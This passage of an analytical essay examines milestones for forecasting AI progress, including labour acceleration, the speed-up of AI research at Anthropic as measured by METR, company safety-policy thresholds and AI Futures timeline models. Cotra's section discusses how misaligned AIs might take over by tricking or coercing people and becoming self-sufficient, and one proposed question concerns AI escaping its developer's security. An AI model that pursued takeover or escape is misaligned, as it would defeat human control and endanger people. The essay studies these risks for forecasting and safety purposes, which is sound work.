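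If Epoch AI is right, a labour ministry that treats automated AI research as its early warning of job losses will get the warning after many of the jobs have gone. But if the reply is right, a ministry that watches only ordinary remote work could miss the start of much faster change. It is sensible to watch a milestone on each route, because which one arrives first is evidence about who is right. Epoch AI's argument is about economic value, so it counts more against using the research milestone to forecast economic effects than against using it to forecast superintelligence. AI could add most of its value in offices and shops even if the path to superintelligence ran through AI research.

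A middle-level threshold can also become outdated, though more slowly than a test. Greenblatt describes his levels as a compromise between describing an AI's effects and describing, more loosely, how capable it is. The levels compare the AI's help with having a company's employees work faster. A reader pointed out in the comments that companies now train reasoning models with the help of other AIs, which generate data and grade answers. Without that help, the training might not work even if the employees worked twice as fast. By the original wording, an AI as modest as GPT-4.1 might therefore already have passed the twofold level, which Greenblatt clearly did not intend.

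Greenblatt answered that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. The reader then raised the opposite risk, that an AI might be mediocre at ordinary research work but so good at mass-producing training exercises for other AIs that it set off an intelligence explosion without ever reaching the twofold level. They more or less agreed to accept some vagueness, since the reader thought that case unlikely in the short term. Greenblatt could repair his definition by adding a sentence, but nobody can repair a test that way once models have solved every problem in it.

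### Vague targets and precise proxies

The philosopher Toby Ord defends a much vaguer kind of threshold, the point when AI becomes capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress.

A critic objected that these three events are very different and that each is vague. People could argue for years about whether AI "could take over", much as they have argued about whether AGI has arrived. It is also unclear how to tell people who are permanently unemployable from those who are just unemployed. Ord had complained that the term "AGI" becomes less useful as AI gets close to it, and the critic expected Ord's own milestones to have the same problem.

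Ord accepted that his examples were vague and might come at different times, but he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose. He wants to know how long people have to influence how AI turns out, for instance by solving alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) or pausing AI development. He had also cited a threshold that people can verify, the year when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. But forecasting that year still leaves the difficult part, which is working out how it relates to the deadline for influencing AI. The threshold also depends far too much on the last 1% of jobs. People may keep a few jobs because somebody has to be legally responsible or because clients want a human, which doesn't affect how long there is to solve alignment.

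Ord is right that a precise threshold isn't automatically linked to what matters. His complaint about the last 1% is easier to deal with, because a forecaster can ask about 90% of remote jobs, or exclude those that the law or customers reserve for people. The critic is also right that we can't judge whose forecasts were good if nobody can tell when the threshold has been reached, and Ord's reply doesn't answer this.

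Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, and Dan Gardner discuss the same conflict between rigour and relevance in *Superforecasting* (2015). They observe that the big questions people care about are usually too vague to score, while those that can be scored often seem too small to matter. They suggest asking a cluster of small questions that together bear on a big one.

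For Ord's deadline, the cluster might include when AI will be able to do 90% of remote jobs, when it will first complete a month-long research project without help, and when it will first escape its developer's security in a realistic test. Forecasters should write down how far each event would move their estimate of the deadline. These numbers, like Ana's 33% and Ben's 86%, connect the precise questions to the vague one. Forecasters can drop any question whose answer wouldn't move their estimate.

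### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

In early 2026, Cotra asked in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence when there will be a "completely self-sufficient AI population", a milestone she hoped would be both concrete and important. This population includes AI systems, their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain it all. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

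The AIs would have to repair power lines and replace worn-out chips just to keep running. At first they could make room for more copies by writing more efficient software, but eventually they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with pollution and geomagnetic storms, which would require new science. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

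Cotra chose self-sufficiency as her threshold because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so AIs that intend to survive would need to be self-sufficient before causing human extinction. But Cotra notes that AIs might take over while they still depended on people, whom they could trick or force into doing the physical work. She warns against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before putting safety measures in place.

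This definition should last well because it doesn't depend on any particular test, kind of chip or training method. It also reveals disagreements that milder wording hides. Two people are much less likely to misunderstand each other when discussing whether AIs could run the world's chip industry after a plague had killed everyone than when discussing whether AIs can do "virtually all cognitive tasks". Cotra suspects that many people who believe AGI is already here would find her forecast "absolutely crazy".

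However, nobody can run the test. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, people still do a few jobs, and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. The milestone also depends on deployment. If people went on maintaining power stations that AI was able to maintain, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra counts this dependence as an advantage. She expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, and thinks that anyone who expects a longer delay disagrees with her about something important.

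Readers can't tell from a late date alone whether a forecaster expects AI to be slow to learn the work or companies to be slow to build the robots. As with transformative AI, it is better to ask for separate dates for the capability and its use.

Cotra's milestone is closer to an outcome than to an intermediate step. It is most useful as a source of intermediate steps, and she uses it that way when she asks how a misaligned AI would become self-sufficient and what signs people could watch for. For example, robots might keep a power station running for a year without staff, or a chip factory might operate for a month with nobody inside. The factory's owner could test this by sending everyone home and cutting off contact with them. A factory that passed would still depend on chemicals and spare parts from companies with human staff, so later tests would have to exclude those workers too.

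## Why the speed-up of AI development is a mixed measure

"AI that makes AI development N times faster" looks like a precise threshold because it contains a number. AI companies use versions of it in their safety policies, and forecasters use it to say when takeoff begins. But how fast a company improves its AI depends on much more than how good that AI already is:

- *Capability.* A better model can do more of the research.
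- *Computing power for experiments.* Researchers who have ideas ten times as fast still need chips to test them.
- *The software share.* Progress comes partly from better software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods, and partly from more and faster hardware. Extra research labour mostly speeds up the software.
- *Hardware growth.* A company can speed up by adding chips faster, with no help from AI.
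- *Adoption time.* Staff need months to reorganise their work around a new model.
- *Spending on running the AI.* A thousand copies of a model get through more work than ten.
- *Diminishing returns.* Each improvement may be harder to find than the last.
- *The baseline.* "Twice as fast" could mean twice the pace of 2022 or twice the pace of last year.

Only capability is a property of the AI itself. Two companies could use the same model and honestly report very different speed-ups.

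### Greenblatt's estimate

In December 2024, Greenblatt made a rough calculation that separates several of these factors. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* starts from labour acceleration, the factor by which a company's employees would have to run faster to be as useful to AI research as the AI's help is. He assumes that two-fifths of AI progress comes from software and the rest from hardware. For an AI with a labour acceleration of 3, the calculation goes as follows:

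1. Call a year of progress at the old pace 1. Software contributes 0.4 of it and hardware 0.6.
2. Tripling the labour would, with unlimited chips, triple the pace of software progress. That adds 2 to the original 1.
3. A shortage of computing power for experiments cancels about a quarter of the added 2, leaving 1.5. Software therefore improves at 2.5 times its old pace.
4. Software now contributes 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, and hardware still contributes 0.6. The total is 1.6.

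In general, if *s* is the software share, *L* the labour acceleration and *t* the fraction of the gain lost to the compute bottleneck:

overall speed-up = *s*[1 + (*L* − 1)(1 − *t*)] + (1 − *s*)

This simplifies to 1 + *s*(*L* − 1)(1 − *t*), so the gain over the old pace is the extra labour, *L* − 1, multiplied by the fractions *s* and 1 − *t*. With Greenblatt's numbers, these fractions are 0.4 and 0.75, so only 30% of the extra labour turns into extra speed.

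The two parts can be added, even though better software and more chips multiply each other's effects, because the sum adds exponents. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts a year of ordinary AI progress at about a 15-fold increase in effective compute. If software accounts for two-fifths of the exponent, it gives roughly a threefold gain each year (15^0.4) and hardware gives a fivefold one (15^0.6). When software improves 2.5 times as fast, its yearly gain becomes about 15-fold. Combined with the fivefold gain from hardware, that is a 75-fold increase in one year, which would have taken about 1.6 years at the old pace.

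Greenblatt expects the shortage of chips to become a worse bottleneck as labour accelerates. He compares it to tax brackets, because the first doubling of labour loses less to the shortage than the fourth. For a labour acceleration of 10, he guesses an overall speed-up of 3.2, which implies that 39% of the gain is lost. He also considers the square root of the labour acceleration a reasonable starting guess. Under that rule, a labour acceleration of 3 would make software improve about 1.7 times as fast and progress as a whole 1.3 times as fast. A labour acceleration of 10 would give an overall speed-up of 1.9, far below his guess of 3.2.

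The table shows how much the result depends on conditions outside the AI. Unless a row lists a different value, the software share is two-fifths, the loss is 25% and hardware grows at its old pace.

| Conditions | Labour acceleration | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's main estimate | 3 | 1.6 |
| No compute bottleneck | 3 | 1.8 |
| Half the gain lost to the bottleneck | 3 | 1.4 |
| Square-root rule | 3 | 1.3 |
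| Software share of one-fifth | 3 | 1.3 |
| Software share of three-fifths | 3 | 1.9 |
| Hardware growth stops | 3 | 1.0 |
| Hardware growth doubles | 3 | 2.2 |
| Hardware growth doubles, no help from AI | 1 | 1.6 |

The AI is equally useful in the first eight rows, but the overall speed-up ranges from 1.0 to 2.2. In the last row, a company that uses no AI matches Greenblatt's main estimate by adding hardware twice as fast.

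In the row where hardware growth stops, software contributes 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 and hardware contributes nothing, so progress continues at its old pace. Without AI, progress would have fallen to 0.4, so AI makes it 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, even though a comparison with the company's past would show no acceleration. (In reality, the company would also have fewer chips for experiments than it had planned, and progress would probably fall somewhat below 1.) A definition of "N times faster" therefore has to specify whether the comparison is with the company's past or with what would have happened without AI.

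Greenblatt's definition of labour acceleration also requires that the company spend as much on running AI assistants as on salaries, and that it have a reasonable time, such as six months, to get used to them.

The budget for AI assistants matters because a company that pays $500 million in salaries could spend $2 billion on assistants and get more work out of the same model. That might slow its experiments, because the assistants run on chips that the experiments could have used. Labour acceleration and the bottleneck on experiments would both increase, and the overall speed-up could rise or fall.

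The six months for staff to learn to use a model are harder to apply. If a company finishes a new model every two or three months, the next one arrives before staff have learned to get the most out of the last. The speed of development in July then reflects both a January model they have mastered and a June model they have barely tried, so it can't be used to measure the capability of either.

### One speed, several explanations

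An overall speed-up of 1.8 could come from an AI with a labour acceleration of 3 at a company with all the chips it needs, or from an AI with a labour acceleration of 5 at a company that loses half the gain to a chip shortage. If both companies got as many chips for experiments as they could use, the first would stay at 1.8 and the second would rise to 2.6. A government considering limits on chip sales would want to know which company it was dealing with, but it couldn't tell from the speed-up alone.

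Forecasters have the same difficulty when they try to learn from a mistake. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR adds that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

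Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but METR's overall figure doesn't show where he went wrong. AI may have helped researchers more than he expected, a shortage of chips may have held them back less, or software may account for more than two-fifths of progress. Each mistake would call for a different correction to a forecast for 2027. METR is confident that Anthropic did not get faster by increasing its training compute more quickly, but it needed private data on training compute as well as a measure of speed to rule that out.

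Staff estimates are a poor substitute for such data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

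Greenblatt's square-root rule converts a labour acceleration of 12 into an overall speed-up of 2.0, almost exactly METR's estimate. The match is more a coincidence than a confirmation, because the employees compared themselves with people who had no AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own pace in 2024 and 2025, when staff already used AI for coding. Still, it shows that a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real.

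### Faster than when

Greenblatt measures labour acceleration against employees who have only the AI that was publicly available in January 2023, while METR's baseline starts in March 2024. The same company could therefore be four times as fast by one measure and twice as fast by the other. A forecaster who plotted both figures on one graph would see a false slowdown or leap.

An unusual baseline also distorts the result. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If progress was a fifth slower than normal, a company that doubled its pace from those years would be developing AI only 1.6 times as fast as normal.

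A moving baseline is worse because it can hide a large cumulative speed-up. Suppose a company develops AI 50% faster each year than the year before. After three years it is 3.4 times as fast as at the start, but a policy that requires speed to double from one year to the next would never take effect.

Redwood Research describes a double-counting mistake that forecasters can make even with a fixed baseline. Suppose AI rises from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers during 2027, when progress is already three times as fast as the old pace. That gap took three years' worth of progress at the old pace. If a forecaster expects 2028 to bring five years' worth, they should expect AI to improve by only about 1.7 more gaps of the same size. Predicting five gaps would count the 2027 speed-up twice, because it treats the first gap as one year of progress at the old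 pace.

A speed-up measured today also doesn't show how long it will last, because that depends on diminishing returns to research. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of development, and the latest took twelve months to build. If every generation needs twice as much research as the last, each will still take twelve months. If each needs only 1.5 times as much, the next will take nine months and the one after that less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the next will take eighteen months and the one after that twenty-seven.

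In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, invited AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to a workshop on these possibilities. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that the participants had quite different pictures of automation in mind and often talked past one another:

- In the *explosion* picture, AI does more and more of the research, and each gain brings the next one sooner. Productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold.
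- In the *fizzle* picture, AI also takes over the research, but the results are too small to keep the process going.
- In the picture based on *Amdahl's law*, AI speeds up some parts of the work, such as coding, and the parts it can't do limit the whole.
- In the *expanding pie* picture, further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

A twofold speed-up is compatible with all four. Toner and colleagues also found that people on each side could explain away evidence for the other. Those who expected a plateau could say that AI was automating only tasks that are unusually easy to specify. Those who expected an explosion could say that any bottleneck was a temporary problem with the tools.

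METR looked for bottlenecks and strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and saw none that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. This is some evidence against progress stalling early. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and it says it isn't confident in its conclusion.

### Ideas and engineering

The formula assumes that "software progress" is a single thing that moves at one speed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes this because he thinks AI could speed up some kinds of AI research while barely helping with others. He distinguishes foundational ideas, such as the basic design of language models, from implementing and debugging an existing plan. Someone else in the discussion compared this with other kinds of automation, since today's technology is much better at automating clockmaking than haircuts.

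Byrnes's example is belief propagation, a method of working out many connected probabilities at once, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised in 1982. The method could have run on a 1960s mainframe, so Pearl did not have to wait for better hardware. Byrnes doubts that plentiful computing power and automated engineers would have led anyone to think of it sooner.

The statistician Radford Neal replied that Robert Gallager had thought of it sooner. Gallager published essentially the same method in 1962 as a way to correct errors in transmitted messages, and Neal recognised in 1996 that the two were the same. Another commenter added that Gallager hadn't noticed how widely his method applied, while Pearl had at first considered only problems where it gave exact answers. An AI that could read every paper might have found Gallager's within hours for someone with a probability problem.

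This history weakens Byrnes's example. Some foundational progress comes from connecting existing ideas, and AI may be very good at that. That doesn't mean AI would speed up all kinds of research equally. Kokotajlo, who took part in the same discussion, agreed that a single speed leaves out information and that some areas would speed up more than fivefold and others less. But he disagreed with the claims that AI needs another breakthrough as fundamental as the language model before it can do research by itself, and that fast coding wouldn't help much in finding one. Byrnes said he was raising a possibility more than arguing for it.

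A forecast can change a great deal if AI speeds up only some parts of AI research. Suppose AGI requires three years of engineering at the old pace, followed by a new idea that people would need another three years to find. If AI makes the engineering five times as fast but doesn't help with the idea, AGI takes 0.6 + 3 = 3.6 years instead of six. A forecaster who has heard that AI research is "five times faster" and divides six by five will expect AGI in 1.2 years.

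Toner and colleagues give some support for treating the two kinds of work separately. They divide AI research into the tasks of scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas should get chips, and those of engineers, who write the code and fix the bugs. At the time of their workshop, AI seemed most useful for engineering. They knew of no benchmarks that measured AI's ability to propose new experiments or set the direction of research.

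### Speed-up in companies' safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to safety measures as its models improve, includes a threshold for automated AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it judged that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

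Such a threshold can include much more than AI's contribution, as it did in the March 2025 version of the policy. That version described dramatic acceleration as a year in which the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over two years. Effective compute includes hardware, so a year of very heavy spending on chips would have counted towards the 1,000-fold increase even if AI had contributed nothing.

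Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model could reach the highest level of self-improvement in either of two ways. It could be a research agent better than human scientists, or it could produce an improvement as large as a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The second criterion specifies a baseline and requires the acceleration to last, but people could disagree about what counts as a generation. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covered AI that had caused progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates. It gave no number, so two people with the same data could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

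Anthropic's term "AI-attributable" deals with the problem of chip spending, but applying it requires estimating how fast the company would be without AI. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI, but says this figure is very uncertain. If development is 2.0 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so the AI-attributable speed-up is 1.8. Alternatively, the company would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it 2.0 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. By either calculation, the company has doubled its speed but fallen just short of an AI-attributable doubling.

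Informed people have interpreted the evidence differently. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seems to have been crossed already. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough to allow that, since attributing 80% of the increase to AI gives a speed-up from AI of 1.24 to 2.6.

### Leading a quarter of the work without doubling the speed

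In September 2026, Anthropic published two findings, five days apart, about how much its models contribute to AI research. The first came from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates how much of each task AI does, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

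The second was in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic stated that its internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and that the model was far from being able to substitute for the company's research staff.

The two findings are compatible because Claude can contribute to a large share of the work without making progress much faster. Suppose Anthropic's research consists of 100 hours of tasks. Claude leads 26 of those hours and makes them three times as fast, collaborates on 64 and makes them 1.5 times as fast, and has no effect on the other 10. The work now takes 8.7 + 42.7 + 10 = 61 hours, which is a labour acceleration of 1.6. With a software share of two-fifths and a 25% loss to the bottleneck, overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast. Even if the tasks Claude leads took no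 time, the rest would take 53 hours, and overall progress would still be less than 1.3 times as fast.

These speeds are invented, and the real effect was probably larger. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 at the time. But the example leaves out a kind of bottleneck that Anthropic has run into. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, people's ability to review it became the limit. The index can therefore rise while the company gets hardly any faster.

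The speed-up must also be "sustained." The index covers August, and Claude's share had risen from almost nothing in six months. A company that reached twice its old speed in August would not yet have sustained it by September.

The index itself has weaknesses as a measure of automation. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 types. Claude then studied how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work. If Claude overrated its own contribution, the index would rise without any speed-up in AI development. Anthropic also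 acknowledges that there is no standard method for making different companies' figures comparable.

Anthropic's finding about speed was less secure than it looked. The company cited outside testing by METR (2026), which had tried Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR stressed that it wasn't checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Six weeks later, after studying internal data, METR published its estimate of a doubling. It also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and concluded that the report "overall understates" the acceleration already under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

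Part of the change came from counting more models. The system card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's comparable figure is higher, at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), because METR included models that Anthropic had trained but not released. Both figures come from an index of benchmark scores, so they measure progress on tasks that are easy to check. METR warns that they could therefore exaggerate the real improvement.

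### What speed is good for

For some purposes, a mixed measure is what people need. If AI progress doubles in speed, a regulator that takes a year to write a rule will face two years' worth of new capabilities by the time it finishes, whatever caused the speed-up. Toner and colleagues list shorter reaction time as one of the two main risks of automated AI research, alongside people's declining ability to understand and control the process. Faster progress gives researchers, executives and governments less chance to notice a dangerous capability or a model with harmful goals, and may widen the gap between the models inside companies and those the public can see. Responding to METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly wrote that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly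 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The regulator doesn't need to know how much of the speed-up is "AI-attributable". If the pace of progress doubles because a company bought more chips, the regulator has just as little time to respond as if AI had caused the doubling. It would do better to track total speed against a fixed baseline. The causes matter to a forecaster who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue, because a burst of chip buying ends when the money runs out, while AI that improves AI research could keep making itself more useful.

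Measuring the overall speed of AI development also includes the effects of routes to faster progress that nobody thought to list. For example, a reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that is mediocre at ordinary research work but very good at mass-producing training exercises for other AIs. This kind of mass production had begun by 2025. An employee of a leading AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using AI to create around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

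One reply to that reader was to use a threshold that is met when either AI doubles the labour that people would otherwise do or AI progress as a whole becomes more than 1.5 times as fast. With Greenblatt's software share and a 25% loss, a labour acceleration of 2 gives an overall speed-up of only 1.3, so the labour condition would ordinarily be met first. The speed condition would be met first only if progress accelerated in some way that the labour condition had missed, or if a company added hardware much faster. In the hardware case, meeting the threshold would be misleading about the AI's capability but would correctly indicate how little time is left.

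However, a speed-up gives a late warning, because a sustained doubling takes months to confirm, whereas evaluators can test a model's ability to do research within weeks of its training. If a policy requires new safeguards once AI progress doubles in speed, and evaluators need six months of data to confirm the doubling, AI will have advanced as much as it previously did in a year before the safeguards are due.

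## Using research labour and automation milestones instead

Labour acceleration leaves out most of the outside factors that make the overall speed-up hard to interpret. If an AI's help is worth as much as tripling every employee's speed, its labour acceleration is 3 even at a company that is short of chips, because the same shortage would hold up faster employees too. Greenblatt chose the measure so that he could discuss what an AI can do without first agreeing about chip shortages or how much of AI progress comes from hardware.

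His definition sets the AI budget (equal to salaries), the time staff have to adapt (about six months) and the baseline (the AI available in January 2023). It assumes that nobody retrains the model or finds better ways to draw out its abilities during that time, and it leaves out hardware research for simplicity.

He admits that some outside influences remain. For instance, under the spending condition, a company that pays its staff $1 million each can buy five times as much AI help per person as one that pays $200,000. The same model could therefore have a higher labour acceleration at the company with higher salaries.

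### What each level might look like

In December 2024, Greenblatt guessed what it would be like to work with AI at three levels:

- A *3x AI* seems about as smart as a junior engineer from the bottom quarter of Google's new hires. It knows far more, works much faster and keeps trying, but it sometimes does really stupid things. It does some of its work in close collaboration with people and some alone, asking for help when it needs to.
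- A *10x AI* seems about as smart as the median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic and has the same advantages. It is still somewhat less reliable than a person.
- *TED-AI*, or top-expert-dominating AI, seems about as smart as a top human expert and beats such experts at virtually every cognitive task because of its other advantages. Its labour acceleration might exceed 30, and human help no longer matters.

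A commenter thought a 3x AI would have to be smarter than that, because OpenAI's o3 already seemed about as smart as a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google. If that is right, an AI can seem as smart as an engineer well before it is as useful as one. The sketches help people imagine the levels but are a poor way to tell which level an AI has reached.

Greenblatt treats TED-AI as a separate milestone because labour acceleration is less informative once human researchers are obsolete. It is hard to picture what employees running fifty times faster would achieve, and by then the company would no longer need them. He later wished he had included another milestone, an AI that can automate all of AI research. This would probably come before TED-AI, because TED-AI can't have any serious weakness compared with people, even one that hardly matters for AI research, such as poor vision.

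### Work that employees would never have done

Greenblatt counts only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, to avoid counting all the data that AI generates for training other AI. This makes his definition depend on what employees do at the time. If nobody at a company built training exercises by the thousand in 2024, but it was part of everyone's job by 2027, an AI's work mass-producing them would count only in 2027, even though its abilities hadn't changed. The company could fix the list of tasks at the start, but the list would cover less and less of what its researchers do.

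An AI that is good only at mass-producing such exercises also gets little credit under the narrower definition. It would qualify under the rule that accepts either a labour acceleration of 2 or a speed-up of more than 1.5 times in overall AI progress, but that rule brings back the outside factors that Greenblatt wanted to exclude. Anyone who uses the rule should record which condition was met.

Greenblatt also suggested measuring only engineering. An AI would be at level X if its help were as useful as making research engineers X times more productive. He thinks trials could measure this, though the measure would mean less once AI also does the rest of the research.

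### What productivity studies measure

METR ran such a trial in 2025 with experienced open-source developers. It randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for, and those tasks took 19% longer, although the developers believed AI had made them faster. This result is now mainly of historical interest because it describes the tools of early 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, cites a later METR result in which AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, presumably since they would have had to do some of the work without it.

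Trials like METR's give the best evidence about cause and effect, but they time tasks that developers had already planned, so they miss work that nobody would attempt without AI. They also provide little evidence about AI research at a company that spends as much on AI as on salaries.

Studies of output cover more of the work. He et al. (2026) found that staff at a company that required them to use AI submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) as before. However, this count doesn't measure how large or useful the changes are, and a developer can double it by splitting each change in two.

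Demirer and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Developers would therefore seem up to 2.8 times as productive if judged by activity, but only 1.3 times if judged by releases. The lower figure is closer to what Greenblatt means, since he asks how useful the help is, not how much code it produces. But a count of releases doesn't show whether anyone wanted the software, and most software has nothing to do with AI research.

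AI companies can also ask their own staff. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic employees estimated that AI sped up their coding by about four times on average. The Indian Express reports that the average of twelve times in METR's October polls, which covered all kinds of work, was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. These answers come from people who build AI and have the newest models, but nobody timed their work, and METR's first trial showed that developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all.

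Even an accurate figure needs converting before it can serve as a labour acceleration. The AI Futures Project treats a coding uplift of 4 as equivalent to having four times as many software engineers. Extra engineers duplicate work and wait for one another, so its forecasting model takes the square root, which means that four times as many engineers finish coding only about twice as fast. Coding is also only part of a researcher's work. A forecaster who treats a survey's "4x" as a labour acceleration of 4 will probably expect far too large a speedup.

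### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term "AGI" and forecasts narrower milestones instead. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. It ends with an *automated coder*, which can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.

In the next stage, AI automates *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. A company with an automated coder can carry out experiments much faster, but it soon runs short of chips. Better taste lets it learn more from each experiment. This stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the best human researcher's taste and can fully automate AI research.

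In the last stage, AI improves itself without human help and passes three more milestones:

- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
- *TED-AI* can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as top human experts, or better.
- *Superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

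If the median professional scored 100 on some scale and the best human 200, a superintelligence would score 400. Most kinds of work have no such scale, so this is more a way to explain the idea than a test. Google DeepMind uses a different standard, comparing the AI with a large organisation.

How long the last stage takes depends mostly on a race between two effects. Better taste makes research more productive, but ideas get harder to find. If taste wins, AI's contribution to research doubles faster and faster, even with no extra chips. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take 19 months. If each takes 20% *longer* than the one before, ten doublings take 13 years. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the median simulation had doublings that took 20% longer each time, but in 38% of simulations they got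 shorter. (The model also includes growth in computing power, so its actual takeoffs are faster than this.)

These milestones suit forecasting because reaching each one changes what limits progress. Before an automated coder exists, evidence about coding matters most to a forecaster. Afterwards, research taste and the supply of chips matter more.

### Would the company rather fire its engineers?

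The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company will ever face this choice. If people disagreed about whether AI had passed the milestone, they couldn't settle it by imagining what would happen next, because either decision might ruin the company. The commenter also described a range of cases, from one where losing the engineers would be a catastrophe, to one where it would be a big setback, to one where the company has already let them go because they weren't worth their pay. If AI takes two years to move across that range, it is unclear when it passes the milestone.

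The project accepted the criticism and asked for a better idea, having rejected several alternatives that seemed worse. Another commenter proposed comparing a company's spending on AI with its engineers' pay. Auditors could check this easily, but it measures something different, because Greenblatt's definition assumes equal spending on AI and salaries at *every* level. Even a 3x AI, which still needs engineers to work with, could therefore pass the spending test.

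A third commenter complained that the definition of TED-AI is useless unless the project says how much "virtually all" leaves out, since the last 1% of tasks may be much harder than the 1% before. A company could at least test for an automated coder by running a month-long trial in which engineers may set goals but not write or repair any code, then comparing the results with those of a similar team that had no AI.

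### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, many with guessed values. Thomas Kwa cut this to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). He spent about fifteen hours on the work and describes the values as "basically educated guesses".

Kwa's milestone is the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, *f*. He assumes that automated tasks take almost no time, so people spend all their time on the rest. This multiplies their labour by 1 / (1 − *f*). If AI automates half the tasks, people get twice as much done, and at 99% they get a hundred times as much done. Software then improves at a rate of

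(*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

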